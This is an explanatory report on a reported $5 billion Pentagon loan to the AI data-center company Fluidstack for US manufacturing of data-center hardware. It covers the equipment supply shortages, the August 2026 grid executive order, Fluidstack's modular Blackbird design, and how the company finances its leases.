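# The proposed $5 billion Pentagon loan to Fluidstack for American-made AI hardware

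## What was reported about the loan

On 10 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) was in talks to lend about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a New York company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence. The money would come from the Pentagon's lending office, the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC). Fluidstack would use it to expand US manufacturing of data-center parts, not to build new data centers. The Pentagon had not settled the terms. By early December 2026, neither side had announced a deal.

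OSC dates from 2022. It lends to companies working on technologies that the government judges critical to national security, and also to investment funds. Fortune (2026) described a loan of up to $150 million to one venture capital fund, Mare Liberum. The office began with $984 million in authority for equipment loans of up to $150 million each. Its director, David Lorch, has since put that authority at "over $210 billion" and said that OSC was concentrating on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. The sum in the Journal's story is at the top of that range, which makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm anything about this particular borrower.

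Fluidstack began in London in 2017, then moved its headquarters to New York and turned to building AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Oh Sang-yong's account of the Journal's story for the South Korean news agency Newspim. It has signed leases on data-center sites in several states, including New York, Indiana, Louisiana and Texas, and its business depends heavily on Google and on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fluidstack is what people in the industry call a neocloud, a young company whose main business is supplying computing capacity for AI. Its website advertises "Gigawatt data centers, built in America"; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Unusually for a neocloud, it also runs a manufacturing operation, and a loan for making parts would make little sense without one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that the company was using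 robots to automate the painting of components.

### The reported terms

Newspim and the Thai news site RYT9 described the loan's purpose in nearly the same words, as strengthening the US supply chain and production capacity for certain data-center parts. Those parts could include equipment for power, cooling and connectivity, or computing technology, meaning servers, networking gear and the processors known as GPUs. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb separates these two categories in *Financing the Data Center Boom* and puts the physical and electrical side at 30% to 50% of a data center's capital cost.

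The one hint about what the loan would pay for is an executive order that President Trump signed in August, which several outlets mentioned in their coverage of the talks. Newspim described it as declaring a national emergency over dependence on imported electrical equipment for data centers, while RYT9 described a ban on some foreign equipment in the grid that supplies them. If OSC and Fluidstack had that order in mind, the loan would most naturally pay for electrical equipment. But this is an inference from timing, and none of these outlets reported that the loan was meant to carry out the order.

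All reports so far describe a direct loan, in which the government itself supplies the money. OSC can also guarantee a loan, in which case a bank lends and the government promises to cover losses. The interest rate and other terms could still change. The Russian trade site ServerNews added that Fluidstack had been looking for money for some time and that Erebor Bank, which caters to technology and defense clients, was acting as adviser. ServerNews did not say whom the bank was advising, but the context suggests Fluidstack. It also wrote that the money would "probably" come from OSC, which is slightly more cautious than the other reports.

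The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied that it is in talks with Fluidstack. A spokesperson said the department does not comment on deals in progress or under negotiation until it has issued an official press release. It did comment on a reported loan to Hadrian, a California company that makes aerospace and defense components in automated factories. After the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on 24 November that OSC was in preliminary talks to lend Hadrian $15 billion, a Pentagon spokesperson acknowledged on the record that discussions were in their "early stages" but disputed the figure (Faisal, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*).

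### How large the loan would be

A loan of $5 billion would be the largest that OSC has made. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) and ServerNews both carried this point, and ServerNews added that the margin would be wide. The announced deals bear that out:

- Up to late May 2026 OSC had provided $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing in total, by the count of Bloomberg Government, in *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026). The Fluidstack loan alone would be four times that.
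- In July OSC committed up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works, a maker of drone components, according to ExecutiveGov's *Rocket Lab Lands $150M OSC Loan Pledge for Neutron Rocket*.
- On 7 October, four weeks after the Journal's story, OSC announced a conditional commitment of $1.5 billion to Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide, a semiconductor material. Newsroom America, a site that carries government releases, lists it. The Fluidstack loan would still be more than three times as large.

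Fluidstack's loan would be the largest of the deals OSC has announced, but it may not be the largest of those OSC is considering. The loan discussed in the Hadrian talks would also come from OSC and, at $15 billion, would be larger. However, the Pentagon disputes that amount and had made no commitment to fund the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Considers $15B Loan to Young AI Factory Firm*.

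All of these details about Fluidstack's talks come from one Journal article. Outlets in South Korea, Thailand, China and Russia agree on the main points because they were relaying that article, so their reports are not independent confirmation. The Journal did not name its sources, and nobody has published a term sheet, an application or any other document from the negotiation.

### Two errors in circulation

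RYT9 correctly dates the Journal's story to Thursday 10 September, while Newspim and Phoenix wrongly give the 11th. Phoenix and RYT9 both published their own versions shortly after 10 p.m. New York time on the 10th, so the Journal must have published by then.

News of the talks is often wrongly dated to October because a promotional investment release of 20 October repeated it without saying when it first came out. By early December the talks had been public for about twelve weeks. Counting from the October date gives only six or seven, which makes the lack of an announcement seem less notable than it is.

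Some summaries also misstate the loan's purpose. The Journal's sources described a loan for factories and suppliers, but these summaries treat it as finance for building data centers. The Capitalist's newsletter item *Pentagon wants to write Fluidstack a $5 billion AI infrastructure check* picked TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher Digital as winners, on the grounds that cheap Pentagon money would help whoever owns the land and power supply for Fluidstack's sites. That follows only if the loan pays for building sites. Phoenix stated the purpose correctly but, a few paragraphs later, described the loan as another source of cash for the data-center boom.

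The loan could help Fluidstack's data centers indirectly. Fluidstack needs money for both factories and data centers, so a government loan for the factories might free some of its other funds for the data centers. It would also presumably install some of the parts in its own buildings. But nobody has reported either arrangement, and neither would make this a $5 billion Pentagon loan to build data centers.

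### What nobody has reported

The Capitalist did notice how thin the story was: no rate, no maturity and no project. The full list of gaps is longer.

- The parts. Transformers, switchgear, cooling units, racks and servers would all fit the description, and they differ enormously in who makes them now and how hard they are to make.
- The factories and where they are. Fluidstack has an obvious candidate in Glendale, Arizona, where it leased two warehouses with 1.1 million square feet between them. CoStar's *AI firm Fluidstack lands 1.1 million square feet for Phoenix expansion* (2026) appeared on 30 June, some ten weeks before the loan story. No outlet has connected the loan to that site. The phrase "supply chain" also leaves room for money to reach Fluidstack's suppliers.
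- The maturity, meaning the date by which Fluidstack would have to repay, and the schedule of payments before it. OSC's terms can be unusual: on the Mare Liberum loan, Fortune reported, interest builds up but the fund pays none of it for ten years. Five billion dollars on those terms would be a very different loan from five billion with interest due every quarter.
- The collateral. It is unknown whether OSC would have a claim on factory equipment, on the whole company, or on anything at all if Fluidstack stopped paying.
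- Any government stake. Some earlier OSC deals gave the government shares or warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. ServerNews and Phoenix both mention the practice as background. Neither reported that it was under discussion for Fluidstack.
- Any private money alongside. OSC often wants some. The Hadrian proposal paired the $15 billion loan with $10 billion of private capital, and in OSC's deal with the space-radar company LeoLabs, co-investment matches the government's $150 million dollar for dollar, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026). The same ratio would turn Fluidstack's $5 billion into a $10 billion program. That is arithmetic, though, and no one has reported such a match.

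The amount is also uncertain. "About $5 billion" was a figure under negotiation, and OSC commonly states its commitments as maximums, as it did with the "up to" $820 million for Performance Drone Works.

### The position in early December 2026

OSC usually makes a deal public when it signs a conditional loan commitment, an agreement to lend on set terms if the borrower first meets listed conditions. The borrower can draw on the loan only after a later step, financial close. When the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum received a commitment in October, it warned that the financing "remains strictly conditional and is not guaranteed" (The Vanguard USA, *PsiQuantum gets $150M conditional Pentagon loan commitment*). As far as the public record shows, Fluidstack has not received a conditional commitment.

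After the Journal's story, OSC announced the Wolfspeed commitment on 7 October and PsiQuantum's a day later. It then announced $150 million each for the rocket company Stoke Space in late October, LeoLabs on 4 November and another rocket company, Rocket Lab, later that month. A general freeze on new deals therefore cannot explain the lack of news about Fluidstack. The five commitments total $2.1 billion, less than half of what Fluidstack would receive, and a loan this large may simply take longer to negotiate. The talks may also have stalled or ended, or the proposed loan may have shrunk. No public information shows which explanation is correct.

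On 26 November ServerNews described Fluidstack's Blackbird design, a data center delivered as finished and tested modules. Fluidstack says it can provide up to 400 megawatts of capacity within six months. The company makes the modules at the Glendale plant, using components from around the world. The article did not report that a Pentagon loan had been agreed, and it linked to ServerNews's September article on the talks.

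## The hardware the money would help make

No source ties the loan to Blackbird or any other named product or part. The Journal's description covers almost everything between the power line and the chip, so what a factory loan could achieve depends on which parts Fluidstack would make.

### From the power line to the chip

Power lines carry electricity at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which reduces the power lost in the wires. A chip runs on about one volt. Most of the electrical equipment in a data center lowers the voltage in stages or cuts off faults before they spread.

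1. The grid connection. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own link to the high-voltage transmission network. The local utility has to approve the link and often has to build new lines first.
2. Transformers. A transformer is a steel core wound with copper, and it changes electricity from one voltage to another. Large power transformers in the site's substation bring the supply down to a medium voltage such as 35,000 volts (35 kV). Smaller ones beside the computer halls bring it down again, to 415 or 480 volts.
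3. Switchgear. These cabinets of circuit breakers, fuses and switches disconnect a faulty circuit. They also let technicians shut off one part of the site while the rest runs.
4. Backup power. If the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once and carry the load for a few minutes while generators start.
5. Distribution to the racks. Cables and metal bars carry power to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies there convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.
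6. Chips and networking. The processors do the computing, and optical transceivers turn their electrical signals into light so that thousands of chips can work together over glass fiber. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat.
7. Liquid cooling. Air can't remove heat fast enough from the densest racks, so pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit, which is a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers, passes the heat to the building's own water loop.
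8. Heat rejection. Chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers outside release the heat into the air. Fluidstack advertises a closed loop, which it fills once and tops up only for maintenance and repair. That saves water, but a site that evaporates none usually spends more electricity on fans and chillers.

The full parts list is much longer. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* draws on an inventory of 107 kinds of equipment on the data center's side of the electricity meter alone, 44 of them for backup power.

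### Which parts are scarce

The shortage of large power transformers is the best documented. Many of the published figures come from one energy research firm, Wood Mackenzie, so the articles that repeat them are not separate evidence. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports that in the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Prices had risen about 77% since 2019.

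Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall about 30% short of demand in 2025. Its estimate for 2026 is about 15%, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*. If the two figures are comparable, the shortage has halved in a year, but the energy research group RMI expects shortfalls in grid equipment to last until at least 2030.

Some published waits are longer. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* gives up to four years for a large power transformer. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* gives up to five, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, falls within that pre-2020 range, so the two sources are probably measuring different sizes of transformer. The worst shortage is in units above 100 megavolt-amperes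 (MVA, roughly the number of megawatts a transformer can carry). Rzeczpospolita reported that Hitachi Energy took two transformers of more than 80 tonnes each by road from its factory in Łódź to Warsaw, then flew them to Chicago for an American data center in an Antonov An-124, one of the world's largest cargo planes.

The United States imports roughly 80% of its large power transformers and half of the smaller distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Most come from friendly countries, and Mexico alone accounts for 34% of the import value. Published figures for China's share are harder to reconcile:

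- China supplied only 3% of US transformer imports by value in the year to June 2026, and less than 1% of high-voltage circuit breakers, in an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy that UA.News relayed in *Rystad*.
- Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University put China's share at up to 30% for selected categories of transformers and switchgear, in Rzeczpospolita's account. A high share in a few categories is compatible with a low share overall.
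- Chinese manufacturers make 70% to 90% of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). That appears to be a share of world production, and the laboratory's examples do not include transformers.

The main problem with batteries is dependence on China, whereas with transformers it is the wait. Rystad found that China supplied half of US lithium-ion battery imports by value, and that no other country could replace that volume. Dvorkin's figure for China's share is above 40%.

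American factories cannot currently fill these gaps. The country lacks the capacity to make extra-high-voltage transformers, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and only one domestic company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel needed for transformer cores. Some production of inverters, which convert direct current from batteries and solar panels into alternating current, has moved to the United States, although much of what moved was assembly. Rystad credits a federal manufacturing tax credit for the shift and expects US inverter factories to reach 126 gigawatts of annual output by 2028.

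The evidence on switchgear is weaker. Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages*, a page on a software vendor's site, puts delivery times above 60 weeks in May 2026, up from an average of 44 weeks in late 2025. Demand is rising. Hubbell, an American supplier, reported that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment had grown 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Wood Mackenzie expects the US market for such equipment to grow from $20 billion to as much as $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*).

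RAND studied which parts would be hardest to replace if trade broke down. It scored each component on how few suppliers and importers it has, how volatile its trade is, and whether imports are falling. Equipment for generating electricity was more vulnerable than equipment for transmitting it. Gas and steam turbines rank near the top, while large power transformers are well down the transmission list. Among the data center's own equipment, the exposed parts include metering components, medium-voltage cables and switchboards, which get little news coverage. RAND concluded that no single policy would suit every part, and that only some parts call for support to domestic industry.

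### The August executive order

On 26 August 2026, two weeks before the Journal's story, President Trump signed the order that press coverage linked to the loan talks. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply the whole country. It mentions data centers and AI once, alongside advanced manufacturing and defense production, as reasons the country now depends more on reliable electricity. Newspim's description of the order as an emergency over electrical equipment for data centers is therefore too narrow.

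The order formally finds that foreign supply of this equipment is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy and the economy. It gives two reasons: foreign equipment might contain digital backdoors that allow remote access, and a trade disruption could cut off supply.

Some headlines called the order a ban on foreign equipment. In fact the prohibition applies only if a transaction meets several conditions:

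- The equipment comes from outside the United States, and the buyer initiated the deal after 26 August.
- The equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier with ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity". That term takes in countries under a US arms embargo, and others that the Energy Secretary may add. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counted 24 countries, of which China is the only one that sells the power industry a wide range of equipment.
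- The Energy Secretary has determined that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to security.

The Secretary can also impose conditions on equipment that utilities have already installed, up to ordering its removal, and can approve particular products and vendors in advance.

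It is unclear how much data-center hardware the order covers. It applies to transmission lines of 69 kV and above and excludes local distribution. Its equipment list includes substation transformers, battery storage, backup generators and UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure", but only when they are used in the grid's own substations, control rooms and power plants. A transformer beside a computer hall that steps 35 kV down to 415 volts would seem to fall outside the order. The law firm McGuireWoods nevertheless told clients that the provisions on batteries, inverters and UPS systems were particularly important for data-center projects.

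The Energy Department's rules should settle this. On 9 September, the department asked for public comments by 9 October, and it must publish the rules by 24 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). Rystad said a broad definition of "Covered Foreign Entity" could cover South Korean and Mexican manufacturers that use Chinese components or capital. Those manufacturers are among the main alternatives to Chinese suppliers. Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that industry groups supported the aim of securing the grid but objected to restrictions based on geography rather than on what the equipment does.

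The order provides no money for factories and does not mention OSC, but it could still make American production more attractive. By about 22 February 2027, the Energy Secretary must recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would give priority to US-made energy infrastructure. The department's request for comments also asked about domestic manufacturing capacity. The order defines "foreign-produced" as anything not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so on its face a unit assembled in Arizona from imported parts would not count as foreign, though the parts might.

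(Anyone looking up the order will find it under two numbers. The White House order is 14421 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but 14420 on the White House's own site.)

### How Blackbird works

Blackbird is the best public evidence of what Fluidstack wants to manufacture. The basic block is a computing area with four rows of racks and about 10.5 MW of power, according to ServerNews. Thirty-eight of these blocks make a 400 MW site.

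1. Workers at the Glendale factory build compute modules. Each is a self-contained structure with power, cooling and network systems for the servers already in place. It also has walls that keep the servers' hot exhaust apart from the cool air going in.
2. They build electrical skids. A skid is a single platform that carries medium-voltage switchgear, a transformer and low-voltage distribution gear. It takes in 35 kV and puts out 480 or 415 volts.
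3. They test the units at the factory and ship them complete.
4. Crews at the site connect the units to power, cooling and network lines. The building around them is simple, with a steel frame, insulated metal wall panels and a roof that rests on columns.
5. The customer's racks go in. The design accepts any type of AI chip, and Fluidstack adapts the power, cooling and network systems to each project.

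On an ordinary building site, much of this work happens in sequence. Electricians can't wire a room until builders have finished it, and nobody can test the cooling until the pipes and power are in. A factory can build and test the units while crews at the site are still laying foundations. Remote sites then need fewer electricians and pipefitters, and the same factory team repeats the same job instead of starting again on each project.

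Fluidstack did not invent this approach. Nearly every data-center operator now uses some kind of electrical skid, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Amazon's Project Houdini prefabricates the interior of its server halls, cutting the wait before servers go in from months to weeks. *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) lists Fluidstack beside Siemens, NVIDIA, Vertiv and others whose designs move complex work from the construction site to the factory.

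The speed claim needs more caution. Fluidstack says Blackbird cuts construction time by two-thirds or more, which implies that a conventional project takes at least 18 months. That matches the property firm JLL's global average of 18 months for a 50 MW data center, which an executive of the data-center company IREN cited in Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. But Fluidstack is promising a site eight times that size in a third of the time. Flex, which sells modular equipment, claims a time reduction of only 30%, according to *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%* (Martucci, 2026).

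Fluidstack's website makes more modest claims than the Blackbird announcement, listing building 250 MW within six months of breaking ground as a challenge the company is still working on. A Fluidstack job advertisement, Duke Capital Partners' *Resident Electrical Engineer (PHX)*, describes taking "first-of-a-kind" designs from engineering drawings to repeatable production in Phoenix. The line was evidently not yet producing finished modules at a steady rate when the company wrote the advertisement.

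Blackbird's stated power availability is 99.9%, which allows nearly nine hours without power a year. Data centers for banks or hospitals usually aim for far less downtime. AI training can tolerate more because the software saves its progress and can restart from there. A lower target would let Fluidstack install fewer backup generators and batteries, but the company may have set it for other reasons.

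### A 400 MW site, worked through

Fluidstack has not published a parts list for a site of this size, so the counts below are rough estimates based on the 10.5 MW block and typical equipment sizes.

| Equipment | Per 10.5 MW block | Whole site | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Shared | 5, plus a spare | 100 MVA each; the site draws about 460 MW with cooling |
| Electrical skids, each with switchgear and a smaller transformer | 3 | 114 | No low-voltage breaker carries more than about 6,000 amps |
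| Coolant distribution units | 6 | 228 | 2 MW each |
| Chillers or dry coolers | 6 | 228 | 2 MW each |

The current determines the number of skids. One block draws about 170 amps at 35 kV, but the same power at 415 volts takes about 14,600 amps. That is more than two of the largest common low-voltage breakers can handle together, so each block needs at least three separate supplies. The last transformer also has to be close to the racks, because carrying that much current any distance would take enormous amounts of copper.

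The site's cooling system has to remove about 400 MW of heat from the chips alone. If the water warms by 10°C as it passes through, the pumps must move about 9.6 tonnes every second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under five minutes. In a closed loop, the same water recirculates.

If Fluidstack ordered everything on the day work began, and the modules were ready in 26 weeks as promised, the large power transformers would arrive in week 128, based on the average wait in Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey. The finished modules would stand idle for 102 weeks, almost two years. If the last part to arrive were instead switchgear, with a wait of 60 weeks by Enki AI's figure, the delay would be 34 weeks.

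Some late parts matter more than others. If one skid out of 114 is missing, the site loses about 3.5 MW, less than 1% of its capacity. All the site's power passes through five large transformers, which a developer would probably order together from one manufacturer, so a single delay could affect all five. A missing high-voltage breaker or protection system at the substation could leave the entire site without power.

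Such a delay costs far more than the part. In *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), the research group Epoch AI projects a capital cost of $16.5 billion for a 436 MW site in New York State. At that rate, a 400 MW site would cost about $15 billion, chips included. Electrical infrastructure may be less than 10% of a data center's total cost, according to Digital Watch, or less than $1.5 billion here. IREN told investors that it had signed contracts worth $22 million a year per megawatt. On those terms, 400 MW would earn about $730 million a month, so a two-month delay would cost roughly as much as all the electrical equipment. IREN's price includes the chips, so a company that supplied only the building would lose less.

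Bazilian and Baker's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* describes two new data centers in Silicon Valley that are complete but cannot operate because the equipment to supply them with electricity isn't available.

So a six-month schedule works only if the site has a working substation before construction starts, or if the developer ordered the transformers years earlier.

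### What a parts factory could fix

A factory that makes the same skid for every site can order parts before anyone has chosen the site, keep a stock, and send finished units wherever land and power are ready first. If one project stalls, its equipment can go to another. A developer with only one project has to order transformers and switchgear for it and wait. The Climate Leadership Council names custom-engineered designs as one cause of the transformer shortage, and RAND recommends more standard equipment for a similar reason. Standardization works better for skids than for large substation transformers, whose specifications depend on the voltage of the local line.

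But an assembly plant does not by itself add to the supply of scarce parts. If Fluidstack buys transformers and bolts them onto skids in Arizona, it competes with other buyers for the same transformers. The money would reduce the shortage only if it paid for making transformers, breakers or batteries, at Fluidstack or at its suppliers. A new transformer factory would need core steel, from the one American producer or from abroad.

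The $5 billion loan is far more than one assembly plant seems to need, which suggests several factories, large stocks of parts, investment in suppliers, or a move into products that are harder to make, such as transformers. In March, Crusoe, another AI infrastructure company, announced a 352,000-square-foot factory for modular data centers in Brighton, Colorado. Crusoe (2026) put the cost of leasing and fitting out the factory, together with a first batch of modules, at more than $200 million. The loan is about 25 times that figure, while Fluidstack's two Glendale warehouses have a little over three times the floor area of Crusoe's factory. Crusoe's plant is also relevant to whether private money would build these factories without the loan.

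Even if the Glendale factory could equip one 400 MW site every six months, its output of 800 MW a year would cover only about 4% of the expected annual growth in US data centers' demand for power. S&P Global expects that demand to grow from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW in 2030, or roughly 20 GW a year, according to Rzeczpospolita.

Such a factory would not remove several bottlenecks. The United States imports more than 95% of its servers, and Taiwan is the crucial supplier, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a trade group that favors domestic production. Fluidstack could conceivably assemble servers in Arizona, since the loan's reported purpose includes "computing technology", but it would still depend on others for the processors. OSC's loan to Wolfspeed would not reduce that dependence either, because it is for a chip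 material used mainly in power electronics.

A factory also cannot shorten the queue for a grid connection. In a survey cited in a March 2026 Fortune commentary, 44% of data-center leaders reported utility waits of more than four years. Companies can try to avoid the queue by generating their own power, but RAND found that off-grid sites need many of the same vulnerable components. Gas turbines now take an average of six years to arrive in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Anthropic avoided placing a new order by paying $3.4 billion to take over another company's existing orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators.

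## Fluidstack and how it could repay

For most of its history, Fluidstack has rented out other people's chips. Its founders, Gary Wu and Jamie Cox, met as students at Oxford, where Wu read economics and management and Cox read classics. Zhang (张, 2026) writes in *“包养式融资”，估值1200亿*, a feature for a Chinese venture-capital outlet, that researchers and small laboratories waited a long time for graphics chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and paid a lot for them. Meanwhile, gamers and internet cafés owned expensive cards that sat idle most of the week. In 2017 Wu and Cox set up a marketplace where these owners could rent their cards to the researchers and laboratories.

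Fluidstack grew slowly at first because many researchers tried the scattered home machines once and left. In 2020 César Maklary, a former Formula 1 aerodynamics engineer, joined as the third co-founder. The company then began renting whole pools of GPUs from businesses and university laboratories and subletting them to AI firms. Orders rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Revenue grew from $1.8 million in 2022 to $30 million in 2023 and $66.2 million in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from audited British accounts.

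Fluidstack's move into building data centers came with a series of large leases from August 2025 and one very large customer. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York, the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported in *Anthropic*. The deal prompted Fluidstack's move to New York, and in March 2026 the company dropped out of a €10 billion AI project in France to concentrate on American work, according to Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Fluidstack's website now lists "onshore manufacturing for all compute & power infrastructure" among the problems the company is working on, which is about the closest it has come to publicly describing what the Pentagon loan might pay for.

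Fluidstack's revenue for 2026 should reach about $660 million, ten times the 2024 figure, according to *Fluidstack 60天内估值翻2.4倍至180亿美元，Jane Street领投15亿美元融资* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's summary of Zhang's article. Most of it would come from Anthropic, which Zhang bluntly says "keeps" Fluidstack, as a rich patron keeps a lover.

### Funding so far

Before its recent rounds, Fluidstack had raised only about $25 million in equity. It also had a $10 billion line of credit for building data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google could reportedly invest $100M in AI cloud operator Fluidstack* (2026). Larger sums followed, though the reports differ in how firm they are:

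- July 2026: $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, which outlets reported as raised. The lead investor was Situational Awareness, an AI-focused fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026)).
- September 2026: $1.5 billion at about $18 billion, led by the trading firm Jane Street. Newspim called this money reportedly raised, while Zhang, also relying on other outlets, treated the round as complete.
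- October 2026: a possible investment at $40 billion. The evidence is a single post on X, relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fluidstack Targeted at $40B as Situational Awareness Seeks Investors* (2026). It described a fund looking for money to invest, so the price is a target at best.

Fluidstack's valuation rose more slowly than the 2.4 times in 60 days that Zhang emphasizes. Investors were already discussing $7.5 billion in December 2025, and by April 2026 Fluidstack was in talks at $18 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street in Talks to Back Fluidstack at $18 Billion Valuation* (2026). The July announcement came months after investors first discussed its price.

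If both rounds closed in full, Fluidstack has raised roughly $2.4 billion in equity. The Pentagon loan would be twice that.

### How Fluidstack finances a data center

Fluidstack can open a $5 billion site without having $5 billion of its own, because other companies own the buildings and borrow to construct them.

1. A site owner leases a data center to Fluidstack for 10 to 25 years. The owners are often bitcoin miners, who already have land and a grid connection. Fluidstack starts paying rent when the building is ready.
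2. Fluidstack sells the capacity to a customer such as Anthropic, and uses the customer's payments to cover the rent.
3. Google promises the owner that it will cover some or all of the rent if Fluidstack can't. This is the lease backstop.
4. The owner borrows against the lease and the backstop to pay for construction.

The backstop matters because a lender to the site owner cares mainly about who will be paying rent in ten years. Fluidstack had revenue of $66 million in 2024, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a credit rating only one or two steps below the top.

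| Site | Capacity | Term | Total rent | Google's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf, three leases) | Over 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Abernathy, Texas (joint venture with TeraWulf) | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8) | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | Lease payments for the full 15 years |

The Lake Mariner figures come from Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), the Abernathy figures from Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*, and the River Bend figures from Hut 8 (2025). Fluidstack also has a $3 billion lease with Cipher Mining, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025).

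Once every building in the table is running, the rent will average about $1.5 billion a year, more than twice Fluidstack's expected revenue for 2026. Rent on each building starts only when Fluidstack can use it, so the gap isn't alarming in itself. But revenue has to grow very quickly to cover the rent, even before the company pays anything on a factory loan.

Fluidstack will run computing clusters for Anthropic at Hut 8's River Bend data center, according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Strikes Google-Backed $7 Billion AI Data Center Deal*. The lease is "triple net", meaning the tenant pays running costs such as taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. When Hut 8 signed the lease in December 2025, it expected JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange loans for up to 85% of the construction cost. By the end of April, it had sold $3.25 billion of bonds covering 95% of the cost, according to Milbank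 (2026).

The bonds pay 6.192% and fall due in 2042. S&P and Fitch rated them BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, and Hut 8 got back about $184 million it had already put in (Chowdhry, 2026). If the project fails, the bondholders have no claim on the rest of Hut 8's business (Hut 8, 2026).

The rent would exceed the bond payments by only a small margin at first. It rises 3% a year, so a total of $7.0 billion over the 15-year lease implies about $376 million in the first year. Equal annual payments on the bonds over the same period would be roughly $339 million. Investors probably would not have accepted so small a margin from Fluidstack alone.

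### Who pays if Fluidstack fails

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the form of the company's agreement with Google for the first two Lake Mariner leases. Google's duties begin if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay the rent after notice.

1. TeraWulf's subsidiary notifies Google, which has 30 days to check that the default is real.
2. During the first six years of the lease, if the equipment installed can use at least half the agreed power, Google has to take over as tenant. It pays the overdue rent and then the rent as it falls due, though it also gains a right to end the lease early.
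3. After six years, or if the building is less than half equipped, Google can choose to let the lease end and pay a termination fee. In return it receives a stake in the TeraWulf subsidiary, in proportion to how much of the development cost the fee covers.
4. If Fluidstack has missed payments but isn't insolvent, Google can cover the rent and postpone the decision while TeraWulf pursues Fluidstack for the money.

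The promise takes effect only when the lease term begins, so it does not cover a Fluidstack failure during construction. Google pledged its TeraWulf warrants to the project's lenders for that period, which is much weaker protection.

TeraWulf's shareholders paid for the backstop. Google received warrants to buy 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each for the first two leases. When it added $1.4 billion of cover for the third, it received warrants for another 32.5 million shares, raising its potential stake to 14%, according to TeraWulf (2025). Google also has a reason to help Fluidstack because it wants more companies to use its AI chips, called TPUs. Fluidstack was one of the first outside operators to receive them.

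None of this would protect the Pentagon, because Google's promise is to the landlords and, through them, to their lenders. A lender to Fluidstack's factory would have no claim under that promise and could end up worse off if Google stepped in. Google would become the tenant, and Fluidstack would lose the leased building and its income from it. A customer that had contracted for at least 200 MW could stay for up to 12 months, but on terms agreed with Google.

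If Fluidstack ran out of money in, say, 2029 with its Lake Mariner buildings full, TeraWulf would still get its rent. OSC would have whatever collateral it had negotiated, which might be an Arizona factory that had just lost Fluidstack as its main customer.

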